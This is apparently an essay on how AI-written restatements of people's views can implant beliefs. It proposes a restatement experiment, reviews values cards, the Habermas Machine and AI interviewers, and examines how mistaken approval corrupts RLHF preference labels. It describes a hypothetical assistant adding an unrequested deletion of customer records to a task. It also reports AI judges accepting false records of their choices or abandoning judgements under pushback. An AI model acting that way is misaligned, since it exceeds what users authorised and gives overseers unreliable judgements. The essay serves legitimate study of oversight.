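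If the rate was 97% in both directions, nearly everyone would have accepted either assumption. But most people have both livened up a party and felt left out at some point, so the same person could have answered both sets of questions honestly. The two versions in a restatement experiment must therefore contradict each other, not just emphasise different things. People can also reject an assumption that is far enough from the truth. Swann and colleagues mention a very introverted interviewee who answered the party question with "I have never been to a party in my life."

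Experiments by Swann and colleagues suggest that even a careful reader may not be able to tell an implanted view from a real one by what the person says next. They recorded women answering both sets of questions, then had male students rate the women from 1 (introverted) to 7 (extroverted). Students who heard only the answers gave an average of 3.5 after the questions about shyness and 5.5 after the questions about being outgoing. Students who also heard the questions gave similar averages, 3.7 and 5.3. In a second experiment, the ratings still differed when students knew that the interviewer had picked the questions at random from a fishbowl. A user who explains at length why their manager undervalues them may be equally convincing whether the idea came from them or from the AI.

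The people answering were affected too, at least briefly. Swann and colleagues describe an unpublished study by Swann and Hill in which people answered ten questions about being outgoing or ten about being shy. Afterwards, they described themselves in line with the questions, but the effect disappeared within several days. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but the shifts were gone after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If an experiment tests people only straight after the restatement, researchers could therefore mistake a passing effect for a lasting one.

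### What would a full experiment look like?

The researchers first ask employed people to write a few sentences about how they feel about their job. Anyone who mentions their manager leaves the study at this point, since a comment about the manager wouldn't be new to them. Everyone else gets one of five replies, chosen at random. For someone who wrote "I'm tired of my job", the replies might be:

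| Version | What the assistant replies |
|---|---|
| Verbatim read-back | You wrote, "I'm tired of my job." |
| Faithful paraphrase | So you've grown weary of your job. |
| Added content | So you've grown weary of your job because your manager undervalues you. |
| Opposite addition | So you've grown weary of your job even though your manager values you. |
| Credited to someone else | So you've grown weary of your job. Another participant said that their manager undervalues them. |

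The experiment includes the read-back because even a careful paraphrase changes something. Real messages will be longer and more varied, so an AI model would have to write the replies. People who don't know the purpose of the study should check that each reply makes the planned addition and no others.

Participants say whether the reply is right and can correct it, which measures acceptance. After an unrelated task, they take a test of their views, then take it again a week later. Because people may pick up ideas from the first test itself, as possibly happened in Chan and colleagues' control group, half of the participants should skip it. The researchers can then see whether taking it changes the answers a week later.

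The test should begin with an open request, such as asking people to write to a friend about how work is going, because a rating scale can't show whether an idea comes up without prompting. Coders who don't know which reply each person got can then count how many people mention their manager and note what they say. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used a similar measure in one of its studies, in which participants wrote a social media post about their view before talking to an AI and another one afterwards.

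Participants next choose between "my manager undervalues me", "my manager values me" and "neither, or I don't know". The question about where the view came from should be last, because people can tell from it what the study is about. Zindulka and colleagues let people answer only "on my own" or "with AI support". A restatement study needs more options, including "I already felt this, but the assistant was the first to put it into words". Without it, someone whose view the assistant had clarified would have no accurate answer.

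Giving people false grievances about a real manager is ethically problematic, so a milder topic might be better for a first study. Whatever the topic, the researchers should explain the experiment at the end and check that the explanation worked. The conspiracy study did this by measuring belief a third time after telling participants what had happened.

### How would the researchers calculate each effect?

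Each effect is a difference between two proportions. Let U be the share of people in a group who choose "undervalues" after a week, and V the share who choose "values".

- Paraphrase effect = U(faithful paraphrase) − U(read-back)
- Addition effect = U(added content) − U(faithful paraphrase)
- Opposite effect = V(opposite addition) − V(faithful paraphrase)
- Suggestion effect = U(credited to someone else) − U(faithful paraphrase)
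- Ownership effect = U(added content) − U(credited to someone else)

The addition effect is the sum of the suggestion effect and the ownership effect. The suggestion effect is how much an idea changes the user's belief when it is openly presented as coming from elsewhere, and the ownership effect is the additional change from presenting it as the user's own view.

To measure misattribution, let M be the share of everyone in a group who choose "undervalues" and say they thought of it themselves before the conversation. The effect is M(added content) − M(faithful paraphrase). Subtracting the paraphrase group's share accounts for people in the added-content group who really did think of it themselves.

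The numbers in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Version | Approved the reply | "Undervalues" after a week (U) | "Values" after a week (V) | "Undervalues", and says it was their own idea (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim read-back | 99% | 9% | 15% | 7% |
| Faithful paraphrase | 95% | 10% | 15% | 8% |
| Added content | 60% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| Opposite addition | 65% | 7% | 26% | 5% |
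| Credited to someone else | 94% | 14% | 14% | 9% |

Here the paraphrase effect is 1 percentage point, the addition effect is 10 and the opposite effect is 11. Of the addition effect's 10 points, 4 come from hearing the idea at all. The other 6 come from hearing it as one's own view, which is the misattribution effect (14 − 8 = 6).

The approval figures for the two additions add up to 125%, so at least 25% of people would have approved whichever one they were shown, although the two contradict each other. Those people's approval is weak evidence of what they thought. The adoption figures add up to only 46% (20 + 26), so possibly no one would have adopted both, and each addition may have clarified the views of different people.

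The researchers could look further into this by having participants complete a long survey about work several weeks before the conversation, including a question about how often anyone thanks them. If the additions clarify existing views, "undervalues" should mostly affect people who are rarely thanked, and "values" should mostly affect people who are often thanked. The 10-point addition effect might then be 18 points in the half of the sample thanked less often and 2 points in the other half. If the additions implant views regardless of people's circumstances, the effect should be about 10 points in each half.

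Even the first pattern would have two explanations. People who are rarely thanked may already have felt undervalued, or they may find the suggestion more plausible. The experiment can show how much people's circumstances limit which suggestions they accept, but it can't prove that they had a feeling before it was suggested to them.

### How many people would it take?

A standard approximation for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, gives the number needed in each group:

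n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. To detect a difference between 10% and 20%, each group needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196 people, or about 200. Five groups need 1,000 people at the one-week test. If a fifth of participants don't come back, the study has to start with 1,250.

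A sample of 200 people per group is enough to detect the addition effect but not to estimate it precisely. The 95% confidence interval around a 10-point difference would run from about 3 to 17 points.

Two hundred people per group isn't enough to detect the ownership effect, which distinguishes a restatement from an ordinary suggestion. Detecting a difference between 14% and 20% takes about 610 people per group, and a study with 200 would miss it about two times in three. Comparing people who are often thanked with those who are rarely thanked takes even more, because it splits every group in half and then compares two differences. Detecting a 10-point gap between the halves would take roughly 800 people per group, four times the original sample. A team with a limited budget might do better to drop the read-back group than to run all five groups with too few people in each.

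### What could produce a misleading result?

Politeness is the most obvious problem, though it should affect people's approval of the reply more than their answers a week later. Presenting the later test as a general survey about work would help keep participants from feeling they should stay consistent with what they told the assistant.

People may also choose "undervalues" just because they saw the word recently and it feels familiar. The group that reads about another participant is included to check this, since it sees the same idea on the same screen. The comparison is imperfect, because learning that someone else feels undervalued may make the feeling seem normal or make it easier to dismiss as another person's problem. In Cochran's experiment, altered answers influenced students at least as much when they seemed to come from someone else. A sixth group could hear the assistant say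 "I think your manager may be undervaluing you". The speaker would stay the same, and the only change would be that the assistant presents the view as its own instead of the participant's.

Asking participants beforehand "do you feel undervalued by your manager?" also suggests the idea to them, and they may still be thinking about it when the assistant replies. The main comparisons don't need this question, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation. If researchers want earlier information for other reasons, they should collect it weeks ahead and leave out the added content, as with the question about being thanked.

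Participants may also misread the reply. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate their agreement with various statements, read an AI comment and then rate the statements again. When the statement was an opinion, the comment was equally likely to support or oppose the participant's view. People moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, and when asked, many of them turned out to have misunderstood which side the AI was on. In a restatement study, researchers should ask this question last, because asking "did the assistant say that your manager undervalues you?" repeats the suggestion.

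### What if people rate an AI's summary of their belief?

Experiments on other topics can also use a restatement in their measurements. One example is research on whether talking to an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report two experiments with 2,193 Americans, using a method they first published in 2024.

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why they believed it. GPT-4 was instructed to condense their answers into a one-sentence summary, worded as an assertion, that the writer "would concur with". Participants rated their confidence that the sentence was true, from 0 to 100, and said whether it summarised their view accurately. They then had a three-round conversation in which the AI argued against the theory, and rated the sentence again. The second rating question included a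 reminder that they had suggested the theory was true ("you suggested that"), followed by the AI's sentence.

The procedure therefore has the AI restate a person's belief, asks the person to approve the restatement, and later attributes the AI's words to them. Only 5.6% of participants in the standard version of the first experiment said the summary was inaccurate. The summaries may have been good, but writers in Röttger and colleagues' study also approved most of the AI paragraphs that misrepresented them. A summary worded as an assertion could turn "I sometimes wonder whether the moon landing was real" into "the moon landing was fake". The rating scale partly makes up for this, because someone with doubts can rate the sentence 55.

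Costello and colleagues checked whether the measure could explain their results. They worried that, because the sentence often included a participant's specific evidence, a lower rating might mean only that the person no longer accepted that evidence. In the standard version, average belief fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. When they told the model to leave the evidence out, belief fell by 13.3 points. In another group, participants rated the sentence before explaining their reasons, and belief fell by 10.3 points. Neither drop differed reliably from 10.9 points, but the comparisons could only be expected to detect differences of at least six or seven points.

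In the second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory with the AI, but by only 1.4 among people who talked to it about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs are better companions. Both groups had rated AI-written sentences, so the sentences can't explain the difference, and it seems safe to conclude that the conversations reduced belief.

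But the experiments can't show how the summary affected people's beliefs, because no participant rated their own wording of the theory. If reading a crisp summary made people more confident in their theory, the first rating would already include that increase. The comparison between a read-back and a faithful paraphrase is designed to detect such an increase. Researchers could easily add it to a conspiracy study by having some participants rate a sentence they wrote themselves.

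The second experiment also excluded 88 people who had said the summary was inaccurate. This didn't favour one group over another, because they had objected before the researchers assigned anyone to a conversation. In a restatement experiment, the same rule would bias the comparison, because the restatement is the treatment and people's objections are part of its effect.

Suppose each group has 200 people, 20 of whom already feel undervalued, and the added content changes nobody's mind. In the paraphrase group, everyone approves the reply, so 20 out of 200 choose "undervalues", or 10%. In the added-content group, the 20 who feel undervalued approve the reply, and so do half of the other 180. If the researchers count only the 110 people who approved, 20 of them choose "undervalues", or 18%. The addition then seems to have raised the share by 8 points when it had no effect. Studying only the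 people who failed to notice an addition causes the same problem. The main analysis should include everyone, whatever they said about the reply.

Dropouts can bias the result in a similar way if people who dislike the reply quit more often. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 5.1% of people in the full conversation about their theory left before the final rating, compared with 2.4% in the unrelated conversation. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming the conversation had no effect on anyone who left, and the results held up. A restatement study could likewise count everyone who doesn't return as not having adopted the added content, and check whether the effect remains.

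### How much of this has anyone done?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used this whole design. Several studies include parts of it.

| Study | What people received | Opposite versions? | Later test? | Asked about the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | AI rewrite of their own story | No | No | No |
| Swann and Hill (unpublished) | Questions assuming they were outgoing or shy | Yes | Yes, within days | Not reported |
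| Wu and colleagues | AI comment for or against their view | Yes | No | No |
| Zindulka and colleagues | AI ideas and sentences they had asked for | No | Yes, after a week | Yes |

Yang and colleagues came closest to testing a restatement, but they had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the AI's additions from the effect of reading any rewritten version of one's story.

Strandberg and colleagues' choice blindness experiments include some of the missing design features, including a follow-up test a week later. But their participants saw altered versions of their own ratings rather than a paraphrase they knew an AI had written.

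In *What Do You Mean?*, Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond when an AI proposes what their words mean. In a scripted conversation, 20 people had to suggest a good activity for a friend's last day in San Francisco. The system proposed that "good" meant "thrilling", and 15 of them agreed. It then mentioned that the friend loved baking and that a local bakery was offering a class, but said the class wasn't thrilling. Twelve of the 15 chose the class.

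Those 12 people may have agreed to "thrilling" without much commitment. But they had also learned something about the friend that gave them a good reason to choose the class, whatever they had meant by "good". In the same study, the system suggested that a memorable party was a crowded one, and all 20 people disagreed. So people don't accept every meaning an AI offers them, even in a casual, low-stakes conversation. The system never proposed the opposite definitions to anyone, which might have shown whether the 15 had a view of their own about thrilling activities.

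Recruiting enough people for the full experiment should be feasible. Even at 610 people each, the five groups would need 3,050 people, and nearly 4,000 started the first of Costello and colleagues' two studies.

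## Where does oversight of AI rely on people approving restated views?

Costello and colleagues asked people to approve an AI's summary in order to measure a belief. Other researchers use approved summaries to help decide how AI systems should behave. This is one kind of elicitation-based oversight, guiding or checking an AI system by asking people for their preferences, values or judgements and acting on the answers. In its most familiar form, people choose the better of two AI replies and developers train the model on their choices.

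People can be vague about what they want, and there can be too many answers for anyone to read, so some methods have a language model turn the answers into a clearer text for people to approve. The approved text might then shape a chatbot's behaviour, a policy proposal, a research finding or what an AI agent does with someone's files.

### How does a slogan become a values card?

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a GPT-4 chatbot interview 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer a contentious question. Each person chose from three questions, one of which came from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

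"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" follows Charles Taylor in defining a value as something a person looks for when choosing and cares about for its own sake. If you are picking a restaurant to reconnect with a friend, checking that it is quiet enough for a proper talk reflects a value, while checking that it is open is only a practical matter.

The chatbot therefore asks what people pay attention to when they make choices. If someone answers with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If they get stuck, it can ask about a time they lived by the value, or about someone they admire. GPT-4 then writes a "values card" with a title, an instruction for ChatGPT and a short list of things to attend to. The person can ask for changes before moving on.

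About 97% of participants reached a card, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. The paper includes one full conversation with a participant. An AI model had rated this person's first answer the most ideological on the abortion question. They wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred and that she would be committing murder. They later mentioned a pregnancy scare of their own. The table compares some of what they said with the chatbot's restatements.

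| What the participant said | How the chatbot restated it |
|---|---|
| They would have had an abortion, because they were in college and more concerned about themselves | They were torn between their situation and their faith |
| They had matured in their faith and were no longer pro-choice | They value the process of maturing and reflecting |
| They were scared and worried, and did not fully consider the outcome | When making decisions, they attend to fear and worry and reflect on the full outcomes |

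The restatements are plausible, but each contains something the participant hadn't said, such as that they felt torn. The participant didn't correct any of the three. When the chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made them more confident and more aligned with their values, they said yes and repeated both phrases.

The card, "Religious Adherence", contained an instruction for ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It listed "feelings of loyalty and blessing", neither of which the participant had mentioned, and left out abortion and the sanctity of life. The participant replied "Yes exactly", but limited this approval to Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own faith.

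The chatbot answered that the card was personal and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone. This seems to conflict with the project's aim of collecting cards to guide a shared model, and the card did go into the shared collection. When the participant objected again, the chatbot asked them to consider only their own conversations with ChatGPT, and they said "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked them for submitting their value, and the transcript shows no revised card.

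This participant objected to the part of the card that conflicted with a firm belief but ignored the smaller additions, so the final "yes" didn't cover everything on the card. Voters in the Argentine choice blindness study were also much better at catching changes to their strongest views.

Klingefjord and colleagues see the move away from the slogan as a success because it uncovers a more personal value that other people can relate to. They also found that people who began with ideological answers felt as well represented as everyone else. This may be evidence that the chatbot didn't push those people off their real views, but they would also feel well represented if people tend to approve any sympathetic, well-written card.

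Some participants never saw the card from their own conversation. If the system found an existing card that seemed to express the same value, it showed them that one instead and asked how well it represented them. In a later check, 95% felt that their matched card represented them well. Either the matching was accurate or people readily accept a card that expresses a similar value. Showing some people a card that expresses a clearly different value would help to tell which.

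Participants also saw a mix of cards from their own question and the other two, and picked the ones they thought would be wise to apply to their own. They picked cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. Another possible explanation is that the cards are general enough to sound wise almost anywhere, although people turned down most of them.

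### How do the cards form a moral graph?

The cards alone don't determine which value a model should follow when two conflict. To rank them, Klingefjord and colleagues built a "moral graph", in which an arrow from one card to another means most people who judged the pair thought the second was wiser in a particular context.

GPT-4 wrote a short first-person story for each pair of cards. In one, the narrator used to rely on discipline but often felt exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading, the narrator realised that curiosity works better. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. The finished graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows. A ranking method called PageRank then scored the cards, giving a card more credit for being judged wiser than a high-ranked card than for being judged wiser than a low-ranked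 one.

The participants approved a story about an invented person, not a restatement of their own view. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a "yes" might only mean that the story was convincing. They acknowledge this and say more work is needed on how far a good story can sway people. One test would be to write every story in both directions. If most readers think the narrator grew wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity, and most readers of the reverse story think so too, then we can learn little about either value from the votes.

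Participants also saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position. Elsewhere in the paper, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the 89% as people who endorsed the wiser card ahead of their own. But a participant could think the position was fair and still prefer their own card.

### How does the Habermas Machine restate a group's views?

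The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system that writes a statement on behalf of a group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

In a typical session, five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes a paragraph giving their opinion, and they never talk to each other directly. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses those predictions to run a simulated election and shows the group the statements that do best. The members then rank these themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system revises it, and the members say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised version.

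Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with people by making one member of each of 75 groups a mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Group members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

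Members' approval depended partly on what they had written. In a separate experiment, 245 people wrote critiques and then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They preferred the statements that took the critiques into account. This is better evidence than an approval rate, because people who approve any fluent text would have liked both equally.

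Approving a group statement is different from saying "that's what I think". Tessler and colleagues point out that someone may endorse a statement because the process was fair, without agreeing with all of it.

### Did people deliberate, or take up the machine's wording?

Groups were less divided afterwards. The gap between the share of members on the larger side of an issue and the share on the smaller side grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides to turn a 3–2 split into 4–1 widens the gap by 40 points, so an eight-point rise is roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions.

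Reading other people's opinions doesn't seem to be enough to cause this convergence. Another 372 people rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statements, and their groups didn't converge. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from having any mediator, or from reading a well-written statement of what "we" think.

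After each round, members also reported on their own views. In 60.3% of rounds they said their view hadn't changed, and in 30.1% they said they had moved closer to the group. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they said the final group statement best expressed their current view, compared with 33.3% for their own original words. Because 60.3% and 66.6% add up to 126.9%, members must have said both that their view hadn't changed and that the group statement expressed it best in at least 26.9% of rounds.

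Those people may have found that the machine put their view better than they had. But people tend to remember their earlier opinions as closer to their current ones than they were, so some may have changed their views without noticing. The survey can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine's own slant had shifted people's views. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side were not significantly more likely to move that way. This makes a crude bias less likely, but the estimate from groups that all discussed the same questions was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The researchers also tested only for the side a statement leaned towards. A statement could change how people think about voting at 16 without leaning either way, by presenting it as a matter of maturity instead of fairness.

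For a more direct test, researchers could write two statements that represent a group equally well but stress different reasons, and randomly assign each member to read one. If people later gave the reasons from the version they had read, including reasons nobody in the group had written, they would be adopting the machine's wording. Researchers could also show a group's statement to outsiders. If outsiders' opinions moved just as far, the statement would be persuading people whether or not it reflected their views.

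Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx suggest a different standard. Their DeliberationBench compares the influence of AI models with opinion changes in past Deliberative Polls, in which a representative sample of the public discusses an issue using balanced information. They had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with six models and found that the models influenced them substantially. A match with the polls would be reassuring about the opinions people end up with, but it would not show whether they reached those opinions by weighing arguments or by absorbing a phrase.

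### What do critics say, and how have the developers answered?

Some critics object to making agreement the goal. According to Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy built into the machine. Zaghouani summarises this as a concern that the machine's training data, targets and way of combining views all reflect choices about what deliberation is for.

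An article in Communications of the ACM also criticises the study for measuring agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect or trust each other. In a 2025 letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may have trusted the statements because they thought the machine was objective. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises their concern that this trust could rest on a misunderstanding of how the system works. If so, people might approve a statement from the machine that they would question from a person.

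In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a review by several of the machine's developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) define "common ground" as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which they needn't hold as a deep personal belief. This is the sense Stalnaker used, and it means that people can endorse a statement without adopting it as their own view. That seems a reasonable aim for drafting a compromise, but it doesn't explain why people's own positions moved afterwards, which is the result that raises the question of influence.

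The review also reports that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view and usually felt they had affected the outcome. This is evidence against open coercion, but it may not rule out influence that people don't notice, since most people in the autocomplete experiments also denied that the assistant had influenced them. The developers agree that a process in which people never meet may lose something in respect and trust.

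They are more worried about scale. Five people can compare a statement with what they wrote, but a summary of 1,000 opinions is hard to check for views the machine made up. One proposal is to split 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, write a statement for each group, and then combine the statements ten at a time until one remains. People could inspect the statements at every level. But each level after the first restates earlier restatements, and Belem and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing can make a text sound more and more certain.

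If AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, people may have even less chance to check how their views are restated. *Habermolt* (2026) explores this approach. It starts from the premise that AI mediators save organisers effort, but participants still have to read, write and keep coming back.

Zaghouani proposes letting participants trace each clause of a group statement to the opinions behind it. The software would look for opinions similar to the clause, then regenerate the text without them to see whether the clause changes. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. A clause that no one's opinion supports is probably added content, so tracing would draw attention to additions that people now have to notice by themselves. The design has not been tested.

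Another option is for the AI to ask questions and leave the writing to people. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans. Before discussing a policy in groups of three, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, knowledge and assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video. An AI model rated the discussions that followed the chatbot about 0.3 standard deviations better than those in either of the other conditions.

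People who used the chatbot changed their views after talking to it, while the others changed theirs after the group discussion. The chatbot users may have thought harder, or the chatbot's choice of questions may have steered them. Removing the text that people approve leaves their views in their own words, but it doesn't remove the AI's influence.

### Do AI interviewers paraphrase, and does anyone check their summaries?

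Researchers also use AI to interview people about their work and lives, and those interviews can inform decisions about AI itself. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to a text interview with either a person or an AI, and analysed 41 interviews. One component of their AI interviewer rewords questions to include what the person said earlier, and another writes follow-up questions. A third checks whether an earlier answer already covers a planned question, and if so, the interviewer skips it.

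The researchers told both kinds of interviewer to avoid leading questions. But in a sample conversation about the green transition, someone says they first thought about it at around 20, and the interviewer next asks what "specific event or experience" at that age prompted this. The question repeats the age accurately but assumes that something specific happened. Someone who had become interested gradually might search their memory for an event.

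The component that skips questions also interprets what people say, and they never see its interpretation. If it wrongly decides that someone has already explained why they didn't ask for help, the interview moves on without asking them.

The AI asked more than twice as many questions per interview as the human interviewers and collected about 65% more text. Guven and colleagues found no difference in how specific the answers were, though the study was too small to rule out a sizeable one. They didn't measure whether the AI's questions put ideas into people's answers, which a transcript would let someone check.

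*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which participants in Brazil spoke to a customised version of ChatGPT about their work for 10 to 15 minutes, then asked it for a structured summary and submitted that. The researchers did not systematically collect transcripts. The summary could include suggested themes for the analysis, so the AI had begun interpreting the answers as well as recording them.

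Of the 66 submissions, 61 had the expected format, and 60 participants rated the experience positively. Neither figure shows whether the summaries were accurate, which Gheyi and colleagues say they didn't measure. They call for future researchers to validate such summaries. Without a transcript, the researchers could tell that two submissions described a different interview topic from the one recorded in the participant's questionnaire, but they couldn't have told if a summary had turned "we sometimes skip the tests" into "the team doesn't value testing".

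Submitting a summary is also weaker approval than agreeing to a values card, since a participant can submit one without reading it. Specific corrections would be more informative than approval, as they are when human researchers send participants a summary to approve.

### What does "is this right?" establish before an AI acts?

An AI assistant may restate a task before carrying it out. Suppose a shop owner writes "clean up the customer list", and the assistant replies, "I'll remove duplicates and customers who haven't ordered this year. Is that right?" Removing duplicates is a fair reading of "clean up", but deleting inactive customers is the assistant's addition. A "yes" gives the assistant permission to do both, but it doesn't show that the owner already wanted inactive customers deleted, or noticed that part of the message.

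The owner has more reason to read carefully than the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study, who had little at stake in the AI's paragraphs. The owner can also check the list afterwards, while someone who approves a values card has no similar result to inspect. But if the owner doesn't check until the next mailing, it may be too late to recover the deleted records.

Developers could log how often users correct these restatements, but the rate alone wouldn't show how many are wrong. If users never object to an accurate restatement, the correction rate is the share of restatements that are wrong multiplied by the share of those that users catch. A 5% correction rate could mean that 5% are wrong and users catch them all, or that half are wrong and users catch one in ten.

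To find out which, someone has to compare a sample of restatements with the original requests. Developers could also plant errors in restatements during testing, as Axon does with draft police reports. Ideally, these errors would be realistic, such as an extra step that sounds sensible.

Corrections don't capture everything either. In Habibi and colleagues' study, most people who agreed that a "good" activity meant a thrilling one then chose the baking class instead. An agent that acted on their first answer might have booked something else.

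The assistant could keep its addition separate from the request: "You asked me to clean up the customer list. I'll remove duplicates. Should I also delete customers who haven't ordered this year?" The owner can then say "no" without having to tell the assistant it misunderstood.

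## What happens when the approved view is not the person's own?

If a shop owner carelessly approves an AI agent's plan, the damage may be limited to one customer list. But developers also train models on people's approval, so a mistaken "yes" can affect how a model answers everyone else.

### How does a preference train a model?

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's choices between pairs of replies, called preference labels, and use them to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring reply. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 1 means 73%. Developers then train the AI to produce high-scoring replies more often, with a penalty for changing its original behaviour too much.

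Developers now also train models on text generated from written principles, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) says human feedback still plays a central role. A feedback label records only which reply someone picked, so a careful choice and a careless one are recorded the same way.

### Do raters notice when someone swaps their choice?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the choice blindness method to comparisons of AI replies. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs. After ten of their choices, a new page showed them the reply they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better, except that on four of these pages Wu secretly showed the other reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants couldn't see the two replies side by side on these pages.

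The 50 participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine participants objected to none. The table shows what the participants' explanations drew on.

| Content of the explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the reply they had picked | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the reply they had really picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the reply Wu showed instead | 42 | 21% |
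| Vague praise that could fit either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had picked the explanation that people call Lucifer the "morning star" because of the planet Venus. That reply was swapped for the claim that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised the replacement as specific and accurate.

The 91% covers several reactions. Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly adopted the swapped reply. Over a third described the reply the person had originally picked, so their original judgement seems to have survived. Vague praise such as "Good response. I like it" may just come from people hurrying through a paid task. AI models sorted the explanations into these groups, with manual checks. Nine participants let all four swaps pass but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people noticed and kept quiet.

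Wu swapped the replies after people had chosen, so their original choices were still on record. The experiment therefore suggests that asking raters to review their choices would miss most recording errors, but it isn't evidence that such errors are common.

Wu's experiment also doesn't show that people would miss changes in a paraphrase they knew was a paraphrase. The raters, as in earlier choice blindness experiments, had no reason to doubt the record of their choice, and they were judging unfamiliar text on subjects that mostly didn't concern them. But a paraphrase can do harm that Wu's swaps couldn't, because the approved version may become the only record of what the person thinks.

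### Would AI judges do better?

Some developers use AI models in place of human raters, so Wu ran a similar test on fifteen models. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies and explained its choices. Wu then calmly thanked the model for preferring the reply it had rejected. Nine models accepted this false account of their choice at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

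The models could look back at their own explanations, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had them give their choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. Three other models also did significantly worse, but six still caught nearly every false claim.

In another test, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the thirteen models with usable results. So a model may correct a false record of its judgement and still abandon that judgement when someone disagrees. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind the best current ones, so these rates may be out of date.

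### How many wrong labels does it take to weaken the signal?

Wu tested this separately by reversing labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons, then training reward models on the result. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected replies for a model with 86 million parameters. Halving the gap for a model with 2 billion parameters required reversing about 33%.

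The damage barely showed in pairwise accuracy, the usual quality check, which measures how often the reward model gives the preferred reply the higher score. For the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%.

Suppose, for example, that 80% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and someone reverses a fifth of the labels at random. A now wins 68% of the recorded comparisons, so a reward model that scores A higher is still right. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap for a 68% preference is only about half the gap for an 80% preference.

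Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 replies. Models trained with half the labels reversed chose no better than chance, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. This is unsurprising, because such labels contain no information. But these models' own scores kept rising as they had more replies to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the replies kept improving.

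It also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels for the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% for the clearest ones left it largely intact. Close calls are probably also where people are easiest to lead. However, Wu's reward models were small, and larger ones may be less affected by wrong labels.

### How can approval become circular?

Wu mostly reversed labels at random. An AI system that words people's views for them could introduce errors that all lean the same way, and then help to confirm them:

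1. Someone has a view that is vague or only partly formed.
2. The AI puts it into words and adds something.
3. The person approves the text, perhaps without noticing the addition.
4. Developers treat the approval as evidence of what the person thinks, and use it to train a model or authorise an action.
5. If they also treat it as evidence that the wording was accurate, training makes similar additions more likely next time.

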